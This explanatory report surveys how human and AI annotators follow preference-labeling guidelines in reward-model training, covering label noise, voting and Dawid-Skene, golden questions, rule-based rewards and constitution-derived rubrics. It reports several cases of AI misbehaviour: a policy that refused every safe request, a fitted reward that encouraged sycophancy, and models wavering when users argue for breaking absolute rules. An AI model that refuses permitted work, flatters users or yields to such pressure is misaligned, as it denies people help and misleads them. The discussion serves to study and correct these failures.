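Reward models can also follow the guidelines better than their annotators do, depending on how the annotators' departures are spread. Suppose annotators make the required choice 85% of the time, and compare two ways the other 15% could arise.

| Pattern of departures | Annotators' adherence | Reward model's adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator has a 15% chance of slipping on any pair | 85% | 100% |
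| All annotators choose wrongly on one recognizable 15% of pairs | 85% | 85% |

In the first row, the log-odds favor the required response by 1.73 on every pair, so an ideal reward model always ranks it higher. The second row might describe annotators who always accept confident falsehoods. The labels for those pairs never favor the correct response, so the reward model learns the departure as if it were a rule. Measuring only the annotators' adherence would make the two datasets look equally good.

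Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show that random errors do cancel, within limits. Shen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs, using four public datasets and four language models. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on test pairs. The lower results don't support the researchers' description of performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means about 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model would have lost most of what it had learned.

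They explain the robustness by looking at the predicted probabilities, which moved toward 50% as noise increased. The arithmetic is straightforward. If annotators would choose y1 with probability p and someone reverses a share f of the labels at random, y1 wins with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

With p = 90% and f = 30%, this comes to 66%. The reward model still scores the response higher, but the difference falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Smaller rewards have the same effect as a stronger penalty for drifting, so a policy trained on noisy labels will move less toward what annotators want unless developers adjust the penalty.

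*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline for reward models trained on graded preferences. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were, 72% when three-quarters were, and 53% when all were. Accuracy fell more on difficult chat questions, from 68% to 55% as the share of random labels rose from a quarter to three-quarters, which is little better than guessing. If a company's guidelines draw fine distinctions between good answers, careless labeling probably does more harm to learning those distinctions than the average suggests.

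Random errors may matter more once developers select heavily for reward. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained reward models on simulated annotators' labels and used them to pick the best response from larger and larger sets. When the labels had no added noise, picking from more responses kept improving the result. With human feedback, selecting harder for reward eventually stops helping, and the paper concluded that simulations may need noisy labels to reproduce this.

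Errors that annotators share don't cancel in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that reward models are likely to learn any bias that shifts labels in one direction for a certain kind of prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that combining many judgments may not remove inconsistencies that depend on the conditions under which people answered.

Majority voting can increase both adherence to the guidelines and the reward for length. In the length example, suppose the company triples its labeling costs by collecting three independent labels for every pair, then trains on the majority. The majority makes the required choice 99% of the time when the favored response is longer and 84% when it is shorter, so adherence rises from 85% to about 92%. But the weight on length also rises, from 0.92 to 1.62. The guideline weight rises proportionally less, from 2.02 to 3.30, so length becomes slightly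 more important relative to the guidelines.

The most direct evidence that a reward model can follow principles more closely than its annotators comes from Buyl and colleagues. On HH-RLHF, human labels went against a consensus of principles in 28.9% of cases, while three reward models did so in only 21% to 23%. The reward models hadn't seen the principles, so the improvement probably came from averaging out annotators' individual mistakes. On the PKU data, where human labels went against the consensus in 14.4% of cases, the two reward models the researchers trained were only about one percentage point better, and the most downloaded one was worse (18.3%). The annotators hadn't seen the principles either, but the same judge scored people and reward models against the same list, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

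A company with its own reference verdicts can check whether it is in the good case or the bad one. To do so, it can divide its test pairs by whether a suspected cue favors the required response, then compare the size of the score differences as well as the rankings. In the length example, the rankings are perfect in both groups, but the average score difference is 2.94 points when the required response is longer and 1.10 when it is shorter. Half the gap between these averages is the 0.92 points that the policy can gain by adding length.

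## Correcting the guidelines and the labels

A company should look first for kinds of response pairs on which many annotators depart from the guidelines in the same way, because these departures don't average out when a reward model is trained on the labels. The company can then change the guidelines, the way annotators work, or the labels themselves.

### The correction cycle

Published advice on annotation tends to follow the same cycle. For preference labels, it looks like this:

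1. Several annotators label a small pilot batch on their own, using a draft of the guidelines.
2. The authors of the guidelines label the same pairs without seeing the annotators' choices, and discuss any pairs on which they disagree.
3. The authors sort the annotators' departures by cause.
4. They revise the text and add decided examples, which are real pairs with the required choice and the reason for it.
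5. Annotators practice with the revised text.
6. Annotators and authors label new pairs, and the company checks whether adherence has risen.

Before the pilot, *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, adds a check of the draft guidelines against a list of common faults, so that experts don't spend the pilot finding gaps that a careful reader would have caught.

Examples that include the correct rating are most useful where a rule depends on a matter of degree, such as what counts as slightly less truthful under InstructGPT's guidelines. One example could show a good recipe rated above another response despite giving the wrong date for the dish's invention, and a second could show it rated below because it gives the wrong oven temperature.

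In the third step, someone has to read each departure. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this for AI annotators because the reference label may be wrong, or the model may have broken the task's rules or missed an exception. Departures by human annotators have more possible causes, and each cause needs its own remedy.

| Cause of the departure | Typical sign | Remedy |
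|---|---|---|
| Unclear or contradictory rule | Annotators read the same passage differently | Rewrite it and add decided examples |
| Misread rule | The annotator's reason misstates a clear rule | Calibration session |
| Error that takes long to find | Annotators see it once someone points it out | More time, or sources next to the response |
| Carelessness | Wrong answers on easy test items | Test items, better pay, replacement |
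| Wrong reference answer or bad rule | The annotator's reason persuades the authors | Correct the answer or the rule |
| Real discretion | The authors disagree even after discussion | Stop counting it as a departure |

A pilot of about 50 items will expose many of these problems. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used a pilot of that size to refine its guidelines before five annotators labeled each item. The paper argues that unclear guidelines didn't cause the remaining disagreements, because all five annotators gave different labels in only about 1% of cases. This is weak evidence, because with five possible labels, five people guessing at random would all choose different labels only 3.8% of the time, and annotators who split between two labels because of an unclear rule would never all differ.

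Measuring improvement takes more pairs than finding problems does. With 50 pairs, an adherence rate of 75% has a margin of error of 12 points. A company would need about 250 pairs in each audit to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85%.

The final audit needs new pairs because annotators may remember the old answers, and the guideline writers may have written the revision to fit those answers. The company should also recheck the old pairs. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) warns that revisions can have unintended side effects and that there is no standard procedure for checking guideline quality. For example, a new rule that the shorter response wins a tie might lead annotators to choose shorter responses that are slightly worse.

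Some advice is to stop making corrections once annotators agree. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a second round with the same experts and a kappa of at least 0.8. With two equally common options, that means 90% agreement, but OpenAI's own researchers agreed on only 73% of summary comparisons. When comparisons are that hard, annotators might reach 0.8 most easily by relying on a shared habit instead of the guidelines.

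None of the projects discussed here published an audit of how closely preference labels followed the guidelines before and after a correction. NVIDIA reported better agreement among annotators, rather than better adherence, after clarifying its guidelines. OpenAI changed the task, the instructions and the supervision together between its two summarization projects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the new instructions.

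The clearest before-and-after figures come from *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles. Twelve candidates for the annotation job labeled 34 remarks, for example by how certain the speaker was. Their labels matched the reference answers 65.4% of the time before training and 92.3% afterward, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88. But the candidates had seen the reference answers before they gave their final labels, so according to the paper, the second figure shows only that they accepted corrections. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* tested refined guidelines on fresh data, with broadly encouraging results, but its annotators were language models labeling biomedical texts.

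### Calibration sessions and test items

In a calibration session, annotators label the same pairs, then compare their choices with the guideline authors' answers and discuss the reasons. This can correct a misreading that an annotator would otherwise repeat for months. *Thomson* stresses that people should label on their own before discussion, since otherwise the group may follow whoever speaks first. It also recommends limiting later discussions to disputed items, which saves time but leaves uncorrected any mistake that everyone made.

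After training annotators, companies can mix test items with known answers, often called golden questions, into their work. Suppose an annotator needs 15 correct answers out of 20 to pass. Someone who follows the guidelines 85% of the time will pass 93% of the time, someone who follows them 70% of the time will pass 42% of the time, and someone tossing a coin will pass 2% of the time. A test of this length catches guessing but can't reliably separate good annotators from mediocre ones.

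*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when annotators earn a bonus for passing a test. If an annotator's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But annotators can respond to a longer, more accurate test by reducing their effort until they only just pass. In the researchers' model, the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would divide the variance by only about 2.4.

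Liu and colleagues conclude that test items should have clear answers and look like ordinary work. They propose finding such items with little effort by using an existing reward model to select the pairs for which its predictions have the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

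They then compared golden questions with obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 annotators. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and the gap was smaller for the obvious checks. So golden questions are better at identifying good annotators, but the experiment doesn't show that they make annotators more careful.

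If a reward model has learned a surface cue, test items chosen with it may fail to catch annotators who rely on the same cue. In the earlier length example, the reward model was most certain when the required response was also the longer one. An annotator who always picked the longer response would get a perfect score on test items selected with that model. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts screen the questions, but experts would find nothing wrong because every answer would be correct.

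Guideline writers can prevent annotators from passing the test by relying on a cue such as length if they include pairs where the cue and the rule conflict. If the shorter response is right in 10 of the 20 test items, an annotator who chooses by length alone will get 10 right and fail.

### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

A majority vote over several labels for the same pair counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that infers the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, without knowing the right answers beforehand (*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, 2021).

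The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when a particular answer is right. For two responses, it contains the chance that they choose y1 when y1 is right and the chance that they choose y1 when y0 is right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer for every pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate their confusion matrix. Also estimate how often each answer is right overall.
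3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the results stop changing.

The formula for step 3 is

P(k is right, given the labels) is proportional to P(k) × P(annotator 1's label | k) × P(annotator 2's label | k) × …

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo 60% each. Ana chooses y1 and the other two choose y0. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if y1 is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if y0 is right. If both answers were equally likely before the votes, the probability that y1 is right is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although the majority chose y0.

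A related method called GLAD gives each annotator a single ability score and each item a difficulty score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when some items are much harder than others, and recommends Dawid-Skene when annotators make one kind of mistake more than another.

In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without deliberately bad annotators, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. But every simulated annotator made mistakes independently, as the formula assumes when it multiplies the probabilities.

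The method fails if most annotators depart from the guidelines in the same way. Suppose five annotators compare 100 pairs, and the longer response is right in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. Four annotators always choose the longer response, and the fifth always follows the guidelines. The majority vote in step 1 picks the longer response every time. In step 2, the four appear to be 100% accurate and the fifth only 60%. Step 3 gives the same answers as step 1, so the calculation stops with 40 wrong answers and the best annotator rated worst.

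The company can start the calculation from known answers instead of a vote, as *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did with 400 human-labeled items. In the example, checking against the authors' answers would show that four of the annotators are right only 60% of the time. If the company cautiously rated the fifth at 95%, that annotator's choice would have a 79% chance of being right in the disputed pairs. But if the company then ran steps 2 and 3 on thousands of unchecked pairs, one round of re-estimation would make the calculation favor the other four's choice again in the disputed pairs, so the company should estimate reliability from the checked pairs alone. If all five annotators share the habit, no set of weights can recover the right label, because none of them supplied it.

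The four annotators are perfectly consistent, so it also doesn't help to exclude responses that fail every consistency test, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends.

AI annotators have the same problem. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 27 models could tell whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. The models tended to make the same mistakes, most often accepting an unfinished task as complete. A majority vote of the top three models was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single model. At least one model in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but voting couldn't identify which one.

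### Narrower questions

Annotators who have to weigh several criteria at once can depart from the guidelines by misjudging an output on any one criterion or by giving the criteria the wrong weights. Companies can reduce the second problem by asking about one criterion at a time.

DeepMind did this with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, each of which an annotator could understand without reading the others. One prohibited financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment. Annotators saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers used these records to train a reward model that predicted violations of each rule. They also had annotators choose the best response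 overall, so broader judgments still influenced training.

Although annotators first took a tutorial and answered comprehension questions, Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that people sometimes disagreed about whether the chatbot had broken a rule, and often lacked the knowledge to judge whether the evidence supported a claim. Clearer rules can't fix that lack of knowledge, so the researchers displayed the search results next to the chatbot's answer to help. They didn't report how often annotators applied the rules correctly. Even with a narrow rule, annotators must decide whether the chatbot broke it, and they may excuse a borderline violation that they would have reported if asked only for the facts.

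*Safe RLHF* (2023), from Peking University, compared asking annotators separate questions with asking a combined one. One set of labels recorded which response was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. The other set recorded a single overall preference for the same responses.

| Question | Agreement between annotators | Researchers' approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 69.0% | At least 90% |
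| Safer | 66.5% | At least 90% |
| Better overall | 61.7% | Below 80% |

Researchers inspected 10% of the labels to get the approval rates, which are the closest thing to a published comparison of how well annotators follow guidelines under two labeling designs. The comparison is rough because "at least 90%" could be a required minimum rather than a measured average, and because researchers who see an annotator's answer before judging it may be inclined to accept it.

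The separate questions were also easier. But if each label is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, both are right only 81% of the time, barely above the rate for the combined question. The main benefit may be that annotators no longer decide how much safety is worth. Developers have to make that choice when they combine the two kinds of label in training. For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the researchers trained a separate preference model on each kind.

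### Expert review of disputed labels

Two projects in 2026 added a layer of review. OSReward sent disputed items to senior reviewers, while the legal benchmark LegalRewardBench removed its disputed items.

For OSReward, three annotators independently judged whether the AI agent in each of 1,128 recordings had succeeded at its task, and had to write down their reasons. Sun and colleagues wanted the reasons to discourage snap judgments and to give reviewers something to examine. All three annotators agreed on 75% of the recordings. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and decided together, without taking a vote. The project discarded 109 recordings for quality problems, leaving 1,019.

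This procedure could correct a mistake made by one or two of the three annotators, but not one made by all three, because unanimous verdicts were final. Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 recordings, mostly disputed ones, as candidates for a set of especially hard cases, and found that 18 labels (about 5%) were wrong. Re-examining a random 100 of the 846 unanimous verdicts would have shown whether the annotators shared any mistakes.

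The published figures suggest that the annotators' average accuracy before the review was roughly 83% to 92%, assuming that every unanimous verdict was correct and that exactly one or two annotators were wrong in each disputed case. The whole process took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per final recording, and each label was a verdict on a single recording. Applying the same method to hundreds of thousands of preference labels would be very expensive, but a company could use it for audits and test items.

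In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preference labels for Chinese legal tasks. Legal annotators first wrote a rubric for each task, a list of criteria for scoring responses. A language model then scored responses against the rubric, except on a few tasks where a formula could compute the score. The researchers paired responses with clearly different scores, and a law student judged which was better under the rubric. They kept a pair only if the student's choice matched the automatic scores, which left 1,331 pairs.

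In a separate double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another 79% of the time and with the automatic preference 80% of the time, counting ties. Agreement with the automatic preference was highest for writing tasks, at 90%, compared with 74–82% for other tasks. The annotation guidelines included the model's reasons for its scores only for writing tasks. The model may have been more accurate on these tasks, or its reasons may have swayed the annotators.

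How much the filter improves adherence depends on how often people and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 85% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the filter keeps the 74.5% of pairs on which they agree, and 97% of the remaining labels are right. Now suppose that both are wrong on the same 10% of pairs, perhaps because a convincing but false legal citation fools them, and that their other mistakes are independent. They then agree on more pairs, 91%, but only 89% of the labels the filter keeps are right.

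The filter also discards useful disagreements. In the independent case, it removes about 25 of every 100 pairs, and the annotator was right in half of them. Those pairs could reveal a bad rubric or a flaw in the automatic scoring. Huang and colleagues invited annotators to note problems with a rubric, and to consider serious professional errors when two responses did about equally well on it. But if an annotator's expert knowledge led them to overrule the automatic preference, the filter removed the pair.

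Removing doubtful pairs is reasonable for a benchmark, where reliable answers matter more than covering every hard case. It is riskier for training data, because a reward model would be trained on few examples of the cases where the rules are hardest to apply. A company could instead use the pairs that pass the filter and send the others to reviewers, as OSReward did.

### Enforcing adherence without losing disagreement

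All these methods push annotators toward the designers' answers. That is appropriate when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment to more cases, but not when they are meant to supply independent evidence. Coyne finds signs of this conflict even in Anthropic's early work, which mostly relied on annotators' own judgment. The researchers ran a shared channel for discussing hard cases, which made those judgments less independent, though it may have been necessary in practice.

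Strict rules can also produce labels that are consistent but useless. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells how UCLA researchers sorted television shows by how violent they were. They worked hard to reach high agreement, but ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Following the rules more closely couldn't have helped, because the rules themselves were at fault.

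Kraus and Kroll nevertheless believe that researchers can separate noise from meaningful disagreement by designing the task well. They would first decide what kind of question annotators are answering. Any disagreement about the number of words in a document is a mistake, but when the answer depends on personal beliefs, as with identifying sexist language, disagreement is information worth keeping. Many tasks fall in between, with guidelines that settle most cases but leave some ambiguous. They also recommend reducing mistakes with pilots, practice rounds, short tasks and control questions, and advise against trying to define every vague concept exhaustively.

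This is sensible advice, but their own case study shows how hard it is to know whether the remaining disagreement is meaningful. They asked 86 people whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, and excluded six who failed a control question. Agreement among the other 80 was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Kraus and Kroll treat the differences as real differences of opinion. However, some participants may have misapplied the written definitions they were given, and a single control question mainly catches people who aren't paying attention. Asking some participants the same questions again would have helped to rule out random answers.

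Companies can reduce the conflict by asking annotators to record both the choice that the guidelines require and any objection to it. A nurse could select the response with the guidelines' outdated dose and flag the dose as wrong, or a contractor could apply a rule about tone while recording that users will hate it. The company could then enforce its rule on tone and have an expert check the dose before using any label on that topic to train the reward model. This will work only if annotators can object without losing time or risking their jobs. An annotator whose bonus depends on matching the guideline writers' answers has little reason to point out that one of them is wrong.

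## Writing the rules into the reward

Even with better guidelines and cleaner labels, a reward model still learns the written rules through annotators' ratings. A company can instead have a language model apply the rules and use its judgments as labels or as the reward. This makes the rules easier to change and enforce, but the language model can misapply them, and the model being trained can exploit whatever the rules leave out.

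### From principles to rules

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained a relatively harmless assistant without human labels about harm, using labels from a language model that followed a short written constitution. They wanted principles that people could inspect and an objective they could change without collecting new human labels.

The principles still reached the reward model only through preference labels, which now came from an AI annotator, and they left that annotator plenty of discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. This matters because a model's priorities can be far from people's, as Buyl and colleagues found for two open models.

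Mu's team at OpenAI had also had problems with human labels. When annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. The researchers blamed such problems on underspecified instructions.

In another case, the annotators may have done nothing wrong. They knew OpenAI's safety policies well and had been labeling similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they collected four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. The model trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers found that only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The instructions had asked for varied responses but hadn't said how many should be refusals. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training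 data, but the imbalance was enough to make it score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

To avoid this problem, OpenAI put the rules directly into the reward. The researchers broke their policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

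R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w1 × φ1 + w2 × φ2 + … + wN × φN

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a number derived from the grader's answers, and each w is a weight. The rules specify which combinations of statements are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. The researchers used them to rank synthetic responses, then fitted the weights to make the total reward reproduce the ranking. For a pair in which the rules put response a above response b, the loss is

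max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 0.5 and a judgmental one 0.8. Without the rules, the loss is 1.3. If the grader is 90% sure that the second refusal is judgmental, and that statement has a weight of −2, the second refusal's total drops to −1.0. The polite refusal now leads by 1.5 points, and the loss is zero.

People on the research team then evaluated policies trained in three ways, without knowing which was which. (For the human labels, they used a corrected dataset with more refusals to mark down.)

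| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights needless refusals and disallowed content equally. A company that cares more about disallowed content could reasonably prefer the human labels. The human labels also did better on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where an automated check found 99.8% of responses free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards. Even the policy with no safety training beat the human labels on F1. The result is better evidence that rules can prevent excessive refusals than that they make a model safer.

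The method also needs a capable grader. OpenAI's largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, but the next largest did so only 75% of the time. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same 518 labeled responses.

Rules about refusing are unusually definite. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with tasks such as essay writing, and suggest leaving qualities like coherence to human labels. The reward model in *RewardAnything* (2025) is more flexible. It reads a written principle together with the prompt and responses, and is meant to apply principles that were not in its training data, so that a company could change the reward by editing the text.

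### A constitution as a weighted sum

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied the idea to a much broader document, Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's public description of how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the grader. One item covers users who argue that the model should break an absolute rule. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers (with a phrase like "just this once"), and 2 if it breaks the rule or comes close.

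The researchers split up items that mixed different behaviors. They divided political balance into two items, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, to distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither. They also scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, because a single weight on a scale from harsh to soft couldn't penalize both.

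Sycophancy needed a different kind of test, because praise may be deserved. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a new response, and checks whether the model's judgment has changed. The test for discrimination removes demographic details instead.

Many items rarely made a difference in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89. The reward is a weighted sum of their scores:

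r(x, y) = β1 × φ1 + β2 × φ2 + … + β89 × φ89

To find starting weights, they had three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) read the whole constitution and rank sets of responses. Each model picked the response that best fit the constitution, then the best of those left, and so on. The researchers fitted the weights for each model to its 800 or so rankings with the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

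P(y picked next) = exp(r(x, y)) / sum of exp(r) over the responses still left

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model should pick the first 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. If the first is removed, it should pick the second over the third 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a one-point difference.

A developer can read and change the weights in this reward model, unlike those in an ordinary one. Gaebler and colleagues changed some by hand, used the new reward to pick the best response from a fixed set for each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those picks. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weights on helpfulness made the models more helpful, but also more harmful when users made harmful requests. The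 researchers could use the rubric to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but not to remove the conflict between them.

The starting weights also showed that one AI annotator had departed from the written guidelines. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma had the full text when it ranked the responses. But Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward would have encouraged it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

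The positive weight on sycophancy may not mean that Gemma favored sycophancy as such. The 89 items overlap, so the weight could come from something that tends to accompany sycophancy, and Gemma also scored the items itself. Either way, a policy trained on this reward would have had an incentive to be sycophantic. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and reverse it.

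They then tested how much the models' ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Penalizing sycophancy substantially reduced this effect for all three models, including on a type of text absent from their training, but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviors couldn't get negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't get positive weights. The rankings then determined how much each behavior mattered, but not whether it was good or bad.

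### Biased labels with nowhere to go

A rubric can also block a bias that nobody has noticed, if none of its items can express that bias. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with gender stereotypes. In each prompt, they described a person and asked which of two jobs would suit that person better. One job was in an occupation where at least 90% of US workers are women, and the other was in an occupation where at most 10% are. They used each description twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

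The base models' preferences matched the stereotype 52–58% of the time. The researchers then flipped each non-matching preference with probability q, using six values of q from 0 to 1. If 55% of preferences match at first, 73% match when q is 0.4 (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.4), and all of them match when q is 1. The researchers trained five neural reward models on 400 of these pairs and refitted the rubric's weights using 200 of them. They then used each reward model to choose responses to 2,000 prompts and fine-tuned policies on those choices.

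As q rose, policies trained with the neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. They also became more likely to recommend films by gender stereotype, although they had been trained only on jobs. Policies trained with the rubric changed little on either task, with or without limits on the signs of the weights.

The neural models take the name and the job as input, so they can learn to favor Ashley for one job and Michael for the other. The rubric has an item for whether a recommendation depends on gender but none for which gender benefits, so a weight on that item can penalize unequal treatment but can't directly favor the stereotype. The bias could enter only through other items that correlate with the stereotypical choice.

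The comparison somewhat favors the rubric, because its weights also had to fit about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, which diluted the bias. The neural models trained only on altered pairs at this stage, and on twice as many of them. Still, the explanation is convincing. It also implies that the protection covers only behaviors without a rubric item, since biased labels can still distort the weight on any item, as happened with sycophancy. A rubric also can't learn a good quality that it has no item for.

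### How well AI annotators follow a rubric

One positive weight for one of three models is weak evidence about AI annotators in general. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran an older and broader test in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They asked AI judges to compare responses on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and to give an overall preference. Across the models compared, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999 on average) but hardly at all with conciseness (0.11).

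The researchers then altered one model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. These priorities are strange, but the instructions left the judges to decide how to weigh the criteria. The judges also weren't recent models.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, removed that discretion. Under their rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on some criterion, the judge must call the case undetermined. Judges may not add weights or priorities, or count which response wins more criteria. The researchers also gave the judges the correct verdict on each criterion, so they didn't have to assess the responses themselves.

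Six open models with reasoning turned off correctly handled every case with a clear winner or a tie. But in the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they wrongly picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these choices depended on the order of the responses. The other 577 all went to the response that won more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding that way.

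With reasoning turned on, the three models tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Models had more trouble with real text. Pan and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of rule for response pairs from MultiPref on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open model did so in 25 of 29. The judges may have followed the rule but scored the responses differently from the raters. Recent models seem able to follow a definite rule when given the facts, and much of the remaining difficulty is in judging the facts.

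AI judges also respond to details of a rubric that shouldn't matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the criteria alone. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the original scale twice and calculated

excess disagreement = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

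When rating summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on the normal scale, but only 80.8% of the time when the researchers reversed the scale and converted the scores back, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped by about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded two points in 30 of the 35 combinations. A reversed scale is unusual, and people might make mistakes on one too, but a judge that relied only on the written descriptions would show no drop.

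*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that different AI annotators can produce different labels when applying the same constitution. A company that switches annotator models may therefore change its reward even if its written rules stay the same.

This does not mean that people would do better. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave human annotators and language models the same long definitions of three kinds of harmful content. The harassment definition is over 300 lines long. The table shows how often three people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree about a user's intent.

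| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Agreement among the models also doesn't show that they followed the definition, since they could share a misreading. But the researchers also examined the 91 cases where most people disagreed with most models, and found that annotators had often ignored the written definition. For instance, annotators flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, without applying the definition's decision steps. A language model can reread the definition every time, but the researchers argue that it is too long for people to keep in mind while labeling.

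### Errors on single criteria

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller questions, but AI graders still answer many of them wrong. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, an AI grader agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports accuracy of 76–79% for three AI judges on RiceChem and about 70% for one of them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

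The same study found no clear difference in accuracy between grading each criterion separately and grading the whole rubric at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria scored alongside it. The two results are compatible, because shifts in both directions would leave average accuracy about the same. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that taking a majority vote over repeated gradings gave consistent but diminishing returns, which would be expected if graders tended to repeat the same mistakes.

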